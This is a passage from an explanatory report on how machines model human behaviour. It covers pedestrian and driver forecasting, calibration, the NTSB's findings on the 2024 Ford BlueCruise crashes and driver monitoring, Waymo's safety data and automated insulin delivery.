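Unlike a level-k model, which requires the designer to write down what people want, a learned forecaster needs recordings of what people did. Researchers often train pedestrian forecasters on two public datasets, ETH and UCY, which contain the paths of people walking through places such as a university campus. A neural network receives 3.2 seconds of someone's movement, often with that of the people nearby, and predicts the next 4.8 seconds.

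A Gaussian trajectory predictor outputs a mean position and a covariance matrix for each future moment. Together these describe an ellipse that should contain the person with a given probability. Training usually minimises the negative log-likelihood, so the network learns to assign high probability density to the places where people went.

A single ellipse works badly when someone could take one of several routes. If a cyclist may turn left or ride straight on, the mean can land on the traffic island between the two routes. Other forecasters therefore predict several possible paths. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested three of these in *Closing the Loop*. Each uses one second of movement and a map of the road to predict six paths over the next 6 seconds, with a probability for each path. Each path has its own ellipses, so the forecast can cover both of the cyclist's routes without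 covering the island.

A set of forecast paths does not change when the car changes its plan. Generative simulators of road users solve this problem by moving everyone one short step at a time. A network trained to imitate recorded behaviour chooses each step from the current scene, so if the car brakes, the simulated driver behind it can brake too. Repeated runs produce different futures. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) tested a driving program among a mixture of these simulated road users and others replayed from recordings. However, each simulated step starts from the errors of the last. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) therefore measures collisions and position errors every half second to show when a model begins to drift.

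Recordings of traffic mostly show how people react to human drivers, and people may react differently to automated cars. In road data from San Francisco and Phoenix, *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) found that drivers cutting in front of Waymo's automated cars accepted a median gap of 7.6 metres, about 2 metres less than in front of human-driven cars. The gap was under 10 metres in 68% of cut-ins in front of the automated cars, compared with 52% in front of human-driven cars. The drivers may have been taking advantage of the automated cars' caution, or they may simply have used the larger gaps that those cars left ahead of them. Either way, a forecaster trained only on ordinary traffic would predict too few close cut-ins in front of automated cars.

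### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. If a forecaster draws 1,000 regions that should each contain a pedestrian with 90% probability, about 900 of them should. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, the probability of falling within d standard deviations of the mean is

P = 1 − exp(−d²/2)

where d is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for an ellipse being wider in one direction than another. This gives 39% within one standard deviation, 86% within two and 99% within three.

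If a forecast of a pedestrian's position has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in every direction, its 90% region is a circle with a radius of 1.07 metres. If the real errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 metres, the circle contains the pedestrian only 59% of the time. A robot that keeps just outside the circle then runs four times the risk its software calculates. The usual accuracy score, average displacement error, cannot detect this problem because it is the average distance between the predicted and actual positions, which does not depend on the size of the circle.

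Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) argue in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* that the usual training method is partly why predicted ellipses are the wrong size. One term in the negative log-likelihood falls as the ellipses shrink and the other falls as they grow, so training can make them too small or too large. The two terms would balance at the correct size with unlimited data, but a network trained on limited data can fit its training examples more closely than it will fit new people, which makes the ellipses too small.

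Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues designed a new training loss to improve calibration. Its first term compares the distribution of d² across pedestrians with the one that a correct Gaussian forecast would produce, and penalises the difference. A second term penalises the distance between the predicted mean and the person's actual position. The researchers retrained four existing networks with this loss on each of four sets of recordings, and calibration improved in 15 of the 16 cases.

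They then had a simulated robot cross the recorded crowds, using each forecaster in turn. The new loss increased the share of successful crossings in 10 of the 16 cases, reduced it in 5 and left it unchanged in 1. The five reductions were one to three crossings each, while the largest improvement was about seven crossings out of 52. In one case the average position error nearly tripled, from 1.14 to 3.25 metres, but the success rate rose from 80% to 91%. The robot took twice as long to cross, so larger safety margins probably explain part of the gain. The pedestrians followed their recorded paths and could not step aside for the robot.

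Good calibration in one place may not carry over to another. When Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues trained one of the networks on three sets of recordings and tested it on the fourth, the new loss still reduced the average calibration error, from 0.196 to 0.152. But when the training and test data came from the same place, the error was 0.056. Conformal prediction can correct a forecaster after training. It uses past prediction errors to build regions with a stated chance of containing the true outcome, but it needs extra data.

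Calibration is also an average over cases. Suppose 80% of pedestrians walk straight on and 20% turn, and a forecaster's 90% regions contain 98% of the first group and 58% of the second. Overall, the regions contain exactly 90% of pedestrians, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But it misses 42% of the people who turn, perhaps into the robot's path.

In shared control, poor calibration can give a machine too much authority. Amirshirzad, Eren and Oztop (2024), in *Context-Based Echo State Networks with Prediction Confidence for Human-Robot Shared Control*, used a learned model's confidence to weight a simulated robot arm's commands against the person's. This reduced the person's workload compared with a fixed weight. However, another model in their comparison was highly confident about movements that clearly missed the required point, so using it would have given the arm's commands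 more weight than the person's when the arm was wrong.

### Whether better forecasts make driving safer

Researchers usually rank forecasters in open-loop tests, which compare predictions with a recording and never act on them. Bouzidi and colleagues report that less than 15 centimetres separates the best 100 entries on one public leaderboard. To test whether such small differences matter, they connected forecasters to two planners and let each combination drive a simulated car through 50 difficult scenes, including merges and pedestrian crossings. One planner used only the most probable future, while the other prepared for several, keeping the first moves the same in each plan so that it could delay choosing between them.

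| Forecaster | Collisions, single-future planner | Collisions, several-futures planner |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the recorded future | 12% | 2% |
| MTR, a large neural network | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini, with 86% fewer parameters | 16% | 2% |
| Simple extrapolation of speed and direction | 18% | 4% |

The choice of planner made more difference than the choice of forecaster. Even with perfect forecasts, the single-future planner collided in 6 of the 50 scenes. With the better planner, the small network had one collision and the large one had four, though a difference of three scenes could easily be chance. The stability of the forecasts also mattered, because some forecasters kept switching between futures, which made the car brake and replan repeatedly.

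Accuracy was still useful, since perfect forecasts gave the best overall driving score with both planners. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* also found that open-loop scores predicted driving performance well across larger and smaller versions of the same model. These findings are compatible because making one model larger can improve many things at once, while a different design may be a few centimetres more accurate but less stable. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) examined the related problem of scoring a car's own planned path. A combined open-loop score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving performance, but its collision component alone had a correlation of only 0.45.

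Bouzidi and colleagues replayed the other road users from recordings, which made the comparison fair but meant that those road users could not react to the car. On a real road, a driver in the next lane may make room if the car signals and close the gap if it hesitates, so "perfect knowledge of the future" is not well defined until the car has chosen what to do.

### Drivers who need time to see and decide

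Cognitive driver models describe the process that leads to an action, including how long it takes. Some focus on delayed perception. *Navigating uncertainty* (Cooke, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) puts the delay in human vision at up to 100 milliseconds, long enough for a car at 30 metres per second to travel 3 metres. In these models, the driver combines late, noisy signals with a prediction of how the car has moved since. If lane-keeping assistance applies a torque that the driver did not expect, the prediction is wrong until new signals arrive. Muscle force also becomes less precise as it increases, so an emergency swerve varies more than a gentle correction.

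Evidence accumulation models focus on the decision. In their most common form, the evidence D changes in each short interval dt by

dD = v·dt + σ·dW

Here v is the strength of the evidence, and σ·dW is random noise. Once D reaches a boundary, the person acts after a further delay for the muscles to respond. With two boundaries, one for going and one for waiting, the model predicts both the choice and its timing.

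For braking, the evidence is often looming, the rate at which the vehicle ahead grows in the driver's view. The driver in the opening example first sees the stopped lorry at 150 metres and brakes 1.5 seconds later, at 105 metres. If the lorry is 2.5 metres wide, its visual angle in radians is about 2.5 divided by its distance in metres, so the angle has grown by 0.0071 when the driver brakes. If the same growth triggers braking when the lorry first appears at 100 metres, the driver brakes after 0.74 seconds and stops 3 metres short, ignoring noise and muscle delay. A model with a fixed reaction time of 1.5 seconds predicts a crash at more than 15 metres per second.

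The faster reaction may be too optimistic. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications on accumulation models in traffic. One early looming model braked sooner than real drivers did behind stationary vehicles. The review supports accumulation as an explanation of response times. Of seven publications that compared it with a fixed perceptual threshold, five favoured accumulation, one found a partial improvement and one favoured the threshold. But several of these seven shared data or authors, and 23 of the 28 shared an author with the review. Accumulation models also did not always predict better than other kinds of model. In one study, a regression model predicted brake timing better.

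Bontje and colleagues also describe a model that gives looming less weight while the driver is looking away from the road. This improved the fit to real crashes and near-crashes, so the model may be useful for drivers using a phone. However, the review excluded studies of drivers taking over from automation, so its conclusions may not apply to someone supervising a Level 2 car.

*Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles* (Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues, 2024) tested how drivers respond to a car's movements. Nineteen people in a driving simulator made repeated left turns across the path of an oncoming automated car, which had right of way. The car appeared 80 metres away, either 4.5 or 5.5 seconds from arriving. In some trials it braked for one second and then accelerated back to its original speed. In others it did the reverse, changed speed for longer or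 kept a constant speed.

Brief braking multiplied the odds of a driver turning first by about 1.6, which would raise a 50% chance to 62%. Brief acceleration had no detectable effect. The model that best balanced fit and simplicity over the 3,800 turns accumulated evidence from the car's distance and time to arrival, with a fixed boundary and an initial bias towards going. It also largely predicted responses to manoeuvres that the researchers hadn't used to fit it.

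A planner could use such a model to choose movements that help other drivers decide, but those movements could also put drivers in danger. In the experiment, the brief braking put the car only 4 metres further back and delayed its arrival by about a quarter of a second, yet it led some drivers to turn in front of the car when it was already speeding up again. A planner also could not safely rely on the same response everywhere, because the participants were all aged 22 to 28, and in another simulator experiment brief braking had no detectable effect on drivers deciding whether to overtake.

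The families of models differ in what they need and how they fail:

| Model family | Data needed | Form of uncertainty | Treatment of human reactions | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-rational | A list of goals and their values, plus a few observed actions | Probability of each action | Usually none | The person has a goal or false belief that the model lacks |
| Level-k | Both parties' costs, a model of the machine and a short record of joint motion | Probability over a fixed bank of policies | The person responds to a simpler model of the machine | Behaviour outside the bank still produces confident probabilities |
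| Gaussian forecaster | Many recorded paths | An ellipse for each future moment | Only those present in the recordings | The ellipse is too small, or lies between two real options |
| Forecaster with several futures | Many recorded paths, usually with road maps | Several paths with probabilities | Only those present in the recordings | The most probable path keeps changing |
| Generative simulator | Many recorded scenes with interacting road users | The spread of repeated runs | Everyone responds to the scene at each step | Small errors build up, or people react differently to automated cars |
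| Cognitive driver model | Timed decisions, often from a few dozen people in a simulator | Distribution of choices and response times | The machine's movements change the evidence | A model fitted to one manoeuvre or group does not suit another |

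## Driving: drivers who supervise and people on the road

The human models in production cars are often much simpler than any of these. The driver monitoring system in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E tracked the driver's gaze with a camera and treated the driver as distracted after 5 continuous seconds of looking away from the road. Looking back for 0.2 seconds restarted the count. In early 2024, two of these cars hit stationary vehicles at motorway speed while running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, and three people died.

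The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, gives the fullest account of the two crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). It reconstructed both crashes largely from data the cars had recorded.

### Two crashes without braking

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda that had stopped in the same lane. The speed limit was 70 mph. Neither the Ford's driver nor its software braked or steered before the impact, which killed the Honda's driver. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol level was nearly four times the Texas legal limit, which may be the reason.

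The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The car sounded a chime and showed a warning 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds. In the last 5 seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitoring software rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Police saw no signs that he was intoxicated, and he later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

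The road was straight and lit, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. The Honda was in view for 396 metres, or about 12 seconds. At the deceleration used in the opening example, 6 metres per second squared, the Ford needed 93 metres to stop, so its driver could have started braking as late as 9 seconds after the Honda came into view. The useful time was shorter, because a distant car barely seems to grow as you approach it. The Honda's image expanded about 16 times faster at 100 metres than at 396. A driver who looked up at the second alert and kept looking would still have had 5 seconds to start braking. Another driver, ahead of the Ford, saw the Honda and changed lanes in time.

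The second crash happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 am on 3 March 2024. A Toyota had broken down in the left lane of a motorway, and the driver of a Hyundai had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Hyundai at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) in roadworks with a 45 mph (72 km/h) limit. The Toyota's driver was standing beside the cars and the Hyundai's driver was getting out. Both died. Again, neither the Ford's driver nor its software braked or steered.

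The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal limit of 0.08. She had also used cannabis, though the blood test could not show how recently. Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the car warned her about looking away. For the last 5 seconds, the monitoring system recorded her looking through the windscreen and rated her as attentive with high confidence. Its camera image from 2 seconds before the impact shows her with both eyes open, holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Phone records rule out a call or text message at that moment but do not cover other apps.

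Driving at 72 mph instead of 45 mph cut the time she had to start braking from 6.3 seconds to 2.3. A bend and a crest limited the clear view of the Hyundai to about 160 metres, and the car needed 86 metres to stop at 72 mph, compared with 34 metres at 45 mph. She may have had even less time, because a car ahead swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly beforehand and may have hidden them until then.

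The design of both cars relied almost entirely on the driver to respond to stationary vehicles on a fast road at night. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's adaptive cruise control was designed to ignore vehicles that its sensors had never registered as moving, because signs and bridges might otherwise cause sudden braking. The owner's manual did not mention this cut-off. Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars, but it acted only when radar and camera together gave a confidence of 5 out of 5. In Philadelphia, the system registered the stationary Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to respond in these conditions.

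### What the monitoring system assumed

Ford's system modelled distraction as one long look away, so it could miss a dangerous pattern of short looks. If the San Antonio driver had repeated his last 5 seconds for the rest of the drive home to Houston, he would have spent 80% of that time looking at the screen without getting an alert, because the system's timer would never have passed 1.6 seconds. Each look was also shorter than the 2-second maximum that US guidelines recommend for in-car displays.

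Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates the safety of new cars, uses a different model in its tests for top ratings:

| | Ford Mach-E, 2022 | Euro NCAP requirements |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated looks |
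| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

Under the European rule, the repeated San Antonio pattern would reach the limit after about 12 seconds. That might still have been too late in the real crash. If the driver looked at the road for 2 seconds between his two alerts, the count would have restarted, and it might have reached 10 seconds only moments before the impact. The 3-second rule would have helped more, because the last alert would have come at least 2 seconds earlier.

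There is little reason to think that 0.2 seconds is enough to find a hazard. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues (2019) in which people could detect sudden, obvious hazards in road videos lasting less than half a second. But half of those videos contained a hazard. When Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) put hazards in only 1% of videos, viewers shown brief clips missed 57% of the hazards. Stationary cars are much rarer than that on a motorway at night. But the videos showed sudden events, such as a car entering the lane, so the percentages do not transfer directly to a stopped car.

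The Philadelphia crash exposed another assumption, that a driver whose eyes point at the windscreen is looking at the road. Investigators tested this in November 2024 in a parked Mach-E at a Ford site. A volunteer sat in the position shown in the crash picture and looked at markers around the windscreen and at a phone held on top of the steering wheel. When he looked at the phone, the system classified him as looking through the windscreen, whether he held it upright or sideways. When he looked at markers just below the windscreen, it correctly classified his gaze as off the road, except that its results for one marker alternated when he held the phone sideways.

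The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot see what is between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The test, which involved one volunteer in one parked car, shows that the error can happen but does not prove that the Philadelphia driver was looking at her phone.

The software's high confidence in Philadelphia was about where the driver was looking, which it may have measured accurately. That confidence did not cover whether she would notice a stationary car and brake, which depended on the alcohol as well as the phone. Ford had not designed the system to detect impairment or drowsiness. A separate feature was meant to detect drowsiness from steering, but it worked only when the driver was steering.

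### Recommendations and responses

The NTSB blamed both crashes on the drivers' overreliance on the automation, and the Philadelphia crash also on alcohol and speed. It asked Ford to revise the monitoring systems in its new cars so that they add up short distractions, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and time alerts to minimise how long drivers look away from the road. It also asked Ford to keep automatic braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, and to restrict speeding. Ford's optional speed assistance allowed up to 20 mph above the limit. In the Philadelphia roadworks, that would have meant a maximum of 65 mph, at which the driver would have had 3.1 seconds to start braking instead of 2.3.

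According to Noble, in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*, Ford said that it would seriously consider the recommendations and that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. The claim about defects is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which was mainly about Ford's design of the system. Ford also called alcohol a key factor in the crashes. That is true of the driver in Philadelphia, but in San Antonio the person who had been drinking was in the stationary Honda.

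From version 1.4, BlueCruise works only when automatic braking is switched on. This requirement would have made no difference in the two 2024 crashes, because neither driver had switched automatic braking off. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said both crashes would still have happened with the updated BlueCruise.

The NTSB can only recommend changes, so forcing them is up to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which opened a preliminary evaluation of BlueCruise in April 2024 and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis. At the end of March 2026, Shepardson counted three pending NHTSA investigations of the system. The United States had no performance standard for driver monitoring, while the European Union required distraction warnings in new models from 2024 and in all new cars from July 2026.

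Similar crashes have happened with other systems. On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of openpilot, open-source driver assistance software that runs on devices people install in their own cars. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the evaluation covers about 30,000 devices and five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles. NHTSA's early view was that the software may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead. A preliminary evaluation does not establish a defect.

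In one of the fatal crashes, a Toyota hit a stopped emergency vehicle in Louisiana. The device's maker, comma.ai, said the device appeared to have been running third-party software. Owners who replace the software may also replace the rules for monitoring the driver, so the maker cannot be sure which model of the driver the device is using.

### Takeover time and understanding the road

Takeover time usually means the interval between a car's request for the driver to take control and the driver's first steering or braking. It matters most at Level 3, where the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. Ford plans to launch a Level 3 system in 2028, according to Noble.

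In San Antonio and Philadelphia, the cars issued no takeover request because the software had not recognised the hazard. At Level 2, drivers often have to notice the danger themselves, so takeover time should be measured from when the hazard becomes visible. A takeover time measured from a loud alarm leaves out the time drivers need to notice the hazard, so it is too short for these crashes.

A fast first movement is also weak evidence that the driver understands the situation. Between 5 and 16 minutes before the San Antonio crash, BlueCruise twice showed a message telling the driver to put his hands on the wheel, and each time he did so within 2 seconds. He would rate as an excellent supervisor on reaction time, but he could touch the wheel without knowing anything about the road.

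Suppose a car is driving itself at 30 metres per second when the driver looks up from a phone to take over. The driver's hands are on the wheel after 1 second, but it takes another 3 seconds to notice a motorcycle beside the car. If the driver swerves as soon as they touch the wheel, a takeover test records a fast time of 1 second, but the car may hit the motorcycle. If they wait until they understand the scene, the car travels 120 metres first. A useful human model has to predict both how long the driver takes to grip the wheel and how long they take to understand the scene. If the software can predict only the time to grip the wheel, handing control back to the driver is a poor fallback.

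The NTSB describes a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens (2007) in which people drove manually while using a display inside the car. Occasionally, just after they looked back at the road, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds from collision. After looking inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds, drivers took 1.5 seconds on average to respond and had no collisions. After looking for more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and collided more often. The San Antonio driver's last three looks at the screen lasted no more than 1.6 seconds each, but he then watched the road for less than half a second at a time, much less than the simulator drivers needed to respond.

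Seeing the hazard may not be enough either. Victor and colleagues (2018), also cited by the NTSB, found that some drivers detected an upcoming hazard but expected the automation to deal with it. This is the false belief about braking discussed earlier with noisy-rational models. Gaze tracking cannot detect this belief, because the driver is looking at the hazard.

### Why drivers rely on the machine too much

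Overreliance is depending on automation more than its performance warrants. Psychologists have found related habits elsewhere, including among clinicians who use decision software. Drivers over-rely on automation partly because it works well. A driver can see the car slow smoothly for moving traffic hundreds of times and perhaps never see how it responds when approaching a stationary vehicle at 70 mph. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. The NTSB concluded that he understood the system, so explaining its limits to him again might not have helped.

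Several studies reviewed by the NTSB suggest that such behaviour is common:

- Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers. The share who were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. Those who were more comfortable also reported doing more other things while driving.
- Mueller and colleagues (2025) recorded everyday driving with a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel. Drivers received a first warning for taking their hands off every 3.2 miles on average, or about every 3 minutes at 60 mph.
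- Reagan and colleagues (2025) found that drivers did considerably more other things with newer systems than with older ones from the same manufacturer. The newer systems steered for longer without interruption.

The everyday recordings are limited because drivers choose when to switch the automation on. If they do so mainly on quiet, straight roads, they might have used their phones more there even without it. Such a choice of roads explains the difference between older and newer systems less well, although different people may buy the newer cars. The survey relies on owners' own reports and does not show that comfort causes distraction.

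Reminders also do not necessarily keep a driver's attention on the road. Drivers need a warning every 3 minutes, which suggests that warnings do not teach them to keep their hands on the wheel. Some may wait for the warning and then touch the wheel. In a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, which the NTSB investigated in 2017, the car's automation was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. The two BlueCruise drivers also received alerts within half a minute of their crashes. These cases are poor evidence that alerts are useless, because they do not show how many other drivers looked up at an alert and avoided a crash.

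Another approach is to involve the driver in steering. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) studied a form of shared control that lets the driver steer gently without switching the automation off. It kept the car less precisely centred in its lane but improved drivers' engagement. The NTSB favours this kind of design over warnings alone, but notes that the benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel. BlueCruise allowed drivers to steer along with it, but in hands-free mode neither driver was doing so.

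Some simple arithmetic shows how much inattention a supervised system can tolerate. Let m be the share of hazards that the machine misses, h the share that a person misses when driving manually, and h′ the share of the machine's misses that a supervising driver also misses. Supervised automation is then safer than manual driving only if

m · h′ < h

Suppose the machine misses 1 hazard in 100 and a manual driver misses 1 in 1,000. If supervisors were as alert as manual drivers, only 1 hazard in 100,000 would get past both. If supervisors miss 1 in 20 of the hazards the machine misses, 1 in 2,000 gets past both, which is half the manual rate. If they miss more than 1 in 10, the combination misses more hazards than a person driving alone. The hazards that the machine misses, such as dark, stationary cars, may also be difficult for people, so h′, the share of them that the supervisor misses,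 can be high even for a fairly attentive driver.

The two BlueCruise crashes don't show which side of this line the system is on. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers have covered more than a billion miles with it in hands-free mode. At the US average of a little over one road death per 100 million miles, more than ten deaths would be expected over that distance. Ford had reported three fatal crashes involving its Level 2 systems by the end of 2025. But hands-free mode works only on motorways, which are safer than the average road, and the reports are probably incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash after two weeks, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, from the NTSB.

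### When the driver overrides the machine

Most designs let the driver overrule the software at any time, so the driver can correct the software's errors, but a driver's mistake can also overrule software that is right. This may have happened in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026, when a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman.

A Tesla driver who crashed into a house had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the company's driver assistance system, according to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). He then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and the car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on, and took the NTSB's finding to suggest that the software was not to blame. Tesla's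 head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the system was not engaged at the time of the crash (Transport Topics, 2026). The NTSB's account and Elluswamy's differ over whether a system still counts as engaged while a driver is overriding it.

The pedal data do not show why the driver pressed the accelerator. He told police that he had passed out, but his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. He may have lost consciousness with his foot on the pedal, mistaken it for the brake or accelerated on purpose. The NTSB called its July findings preliminary, so it is too early to say that he pressed the pedal by mistake. NHTSA also opened a special investigation, and the woman's family sued Tesla, claiming in part that the technology had failed to detect the end of the road and stop.

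A pedal sensor can register an input the driver didn't intend. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford recorded its driver overriding the cruise control 0.2 seconds after the impact, probably because the crash had thrown her against the controls.

Software can sometimes limit the harm from a driver's input without determining the reason for it. Suppose 99 of every 100 full presses of the accelerator on 30 mph streets are deliberate. Capping the car's speed at 40 mph there would delay those 99 drivers by a few seconds. If the hundredth driver still hits a house, the impact would be at 40 mph instead of 70, with about a third of the energy. Some speed assistance systems already limit speed electronically, while others make the pedal harder to press.

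One argument against limiting the driver is that the car can be wrong about the road. The map in the Philadelphia Ford gave a 55 mph limit for roadworks where the posted limit was 45 mph. A car that mistook a motorway slip road for a residential street and held its driver to 40 mph would create a new danger. A driver may also need to accelerate out of the path of another vehicle. The case for limiting the driver is strongest where the car's sensors confirm what the map implies, such as when they detect a house directly ahead.

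### Cars without a supervising driver

One response to unreliable supervisors is to stop depending on them. Waymo's robotaxis have nobody in the driver's seat, so no driver can become inattentive or press the wrong pedal. A November 2026 Fortune article, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, gives the company's main evidence. In more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been.

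How much this proves depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or on their phones, and people in old cars without automatic braking. Suppose 30% of the human injury crashes would not happen if everyone drove sober in a modern car. Every 100 human crashes would then fall to 70, against Waymo's 18, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if such differences accounted for 82% of the human crashes. The comparison also has to match the roads and times of day, since a mile in city traffic is riskier than a mile on a quiet motorway. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, so they look safer than they are unless the analysis corrects for this.

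Waymo did this analysis of its own cars, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even with a fair amount of error. Deaths are too rare to compare reliably, since people driving 270 million miles would cause about three at the US average. The figures also compare driverless cars with human drivers in general, so they do not show how much safer a robotaxi is than a well-designed Level 2 car with an attentive driver.

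A car without a supervising driver still needs a model of human behaviour. It has to predict pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, some of whom may treat it differently from a human-driven car, as the close cut-ins in San Francisco and Phoenix suggest. It also has to interpret the actions of people directing traffic. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars continued to run on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week.

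Most drivers would recognise patrol cars blocking a freeway as an instruction to stay behind them. A car that predicts only where vehicles will move could treat the patrol cars as slow traffic and look for a gap, even if it predicted their positions to within a few centimetres. A driver supervising a Level 2 system who made the same mistake could still brake when an officer waved, but a driverless car has to recognise the signal itself or stop until someone can help.

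## Medicine: patients, clinicians and automated treatment

A driverless car that cannot interpret a situation can usually stop, but stopping is more dangerous for an insulin pump because a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can become seriously ill within hours. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps in November 2026 because of this danger. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), the pumps could raise a false alarm for a blocked insulin line, then suspend insulin until the wearer acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the fault.

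The fault was in the machine, but the harm depended on how quickly the wearer responded. Suppose a wearer needs 0.8 units of basal insulin an hour, and each unit lowers their glucose by 30 mg/dL. If the alarm sounds at noon and they respond in ten minutes, they miss about 0.1 units. If it sounds at 2 am and they sleep until 7, they miss 4 units, and their glucose ends up about 120 mg/dL higher than it would have been.

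A person wearing a pump is part of the control loop, because they eat, exercise and enter numbers while the software adjusts the dose. By contrast, a clinician who uses AI usually receives advice from the software and decides what to do for someone else.

### Forgotten, late and inaccurate meal entries

Hybrid insulin pumps rely on users to announce meals because a glucose sensor detects a meal only after glucose has started to rise, and injected insulin takes time to work. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (2026), a systematic review, notes that people often misjudge the carbohydrates in a meal or fail to announce it, which worsens their glucose control after eating.

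The wearer in the opening example needs 6 units for a 60-gram meal and starts at 120 mg/dL. If they enter 40 grams by mistake, they get 4 units and glucose settles near 180, at the top of the target range. If they forget the entry and the pump gives no extra insulin, glucose settles near 300. An automated pump would respond to the rise. If it gives 3 units over the next hour and nothing more, glucose settles near 210.

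Entering a meal late can be more dangerous than never entering it. If the same wearer enters the meal after that hour and the pump delivers the full 6 units, they will have received 9 units for a meal that needed 6. The extra 3 units would lower their glucose to about 30 mg/dL, which is an emergency. The program can prevent this by subtracting the insulin it has already given for the rise, but only if it matches the late entry to that rise.

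Asking patients for less precision can reduce these errors. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 32 adults who entered every meal as 50 grams and took a fixed dose suited to their usual meal size. Their glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL 79% of the time, compared with 73% on conventional treatment without automation. The study does not show that rough entries work as well as careful ones, because the two treatments differed in automation as well as in how meals were entered.

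### Insulin delivery without meal announcements

Another approach is to remove the need for patients to enter meals. Much of the evidence comes from open-source systems, whose first developers were people with diabetes and their families. When glucose rises unexpectedly, the OpenAPS algorithm gives a series of small boluses and reduces the basal supply, so more of the insulin acts early. It also has to cut delivery quickly once glucose stops rising and avoid treating sensor noise as a meal.

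Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, tested automated insulin delivery with and without meal announcements in 73 adults. Everyone announced their meals for 12 weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned 36 people to stop and 37 to continue for another 12 weeks. In the final two weeks, those who had stopped spent 66% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 69% for those who had continued.

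After adjustment for each person's results before the split, the group without announcements did worse by 2.2 percentage points, or about 32 minutes a day. The 95% confidence interval ran from 89 minutes a day worse to 24 minutes better. Stopping announcements met the trial's criterion for being no worse than continuing them, though neither group reached the common goal of more than 70%.

The difference might be smaller in everyday life, where people who are supposed to announce their meals often do not. The trial also excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets, who probably benefit less from announcing meals because their glucose rises less after eating. However, Lal and colleagues point out that OpenAPS has more settings than any other system and that few specialists know how to adjust them all, so the difference might be larger for people without expert help.

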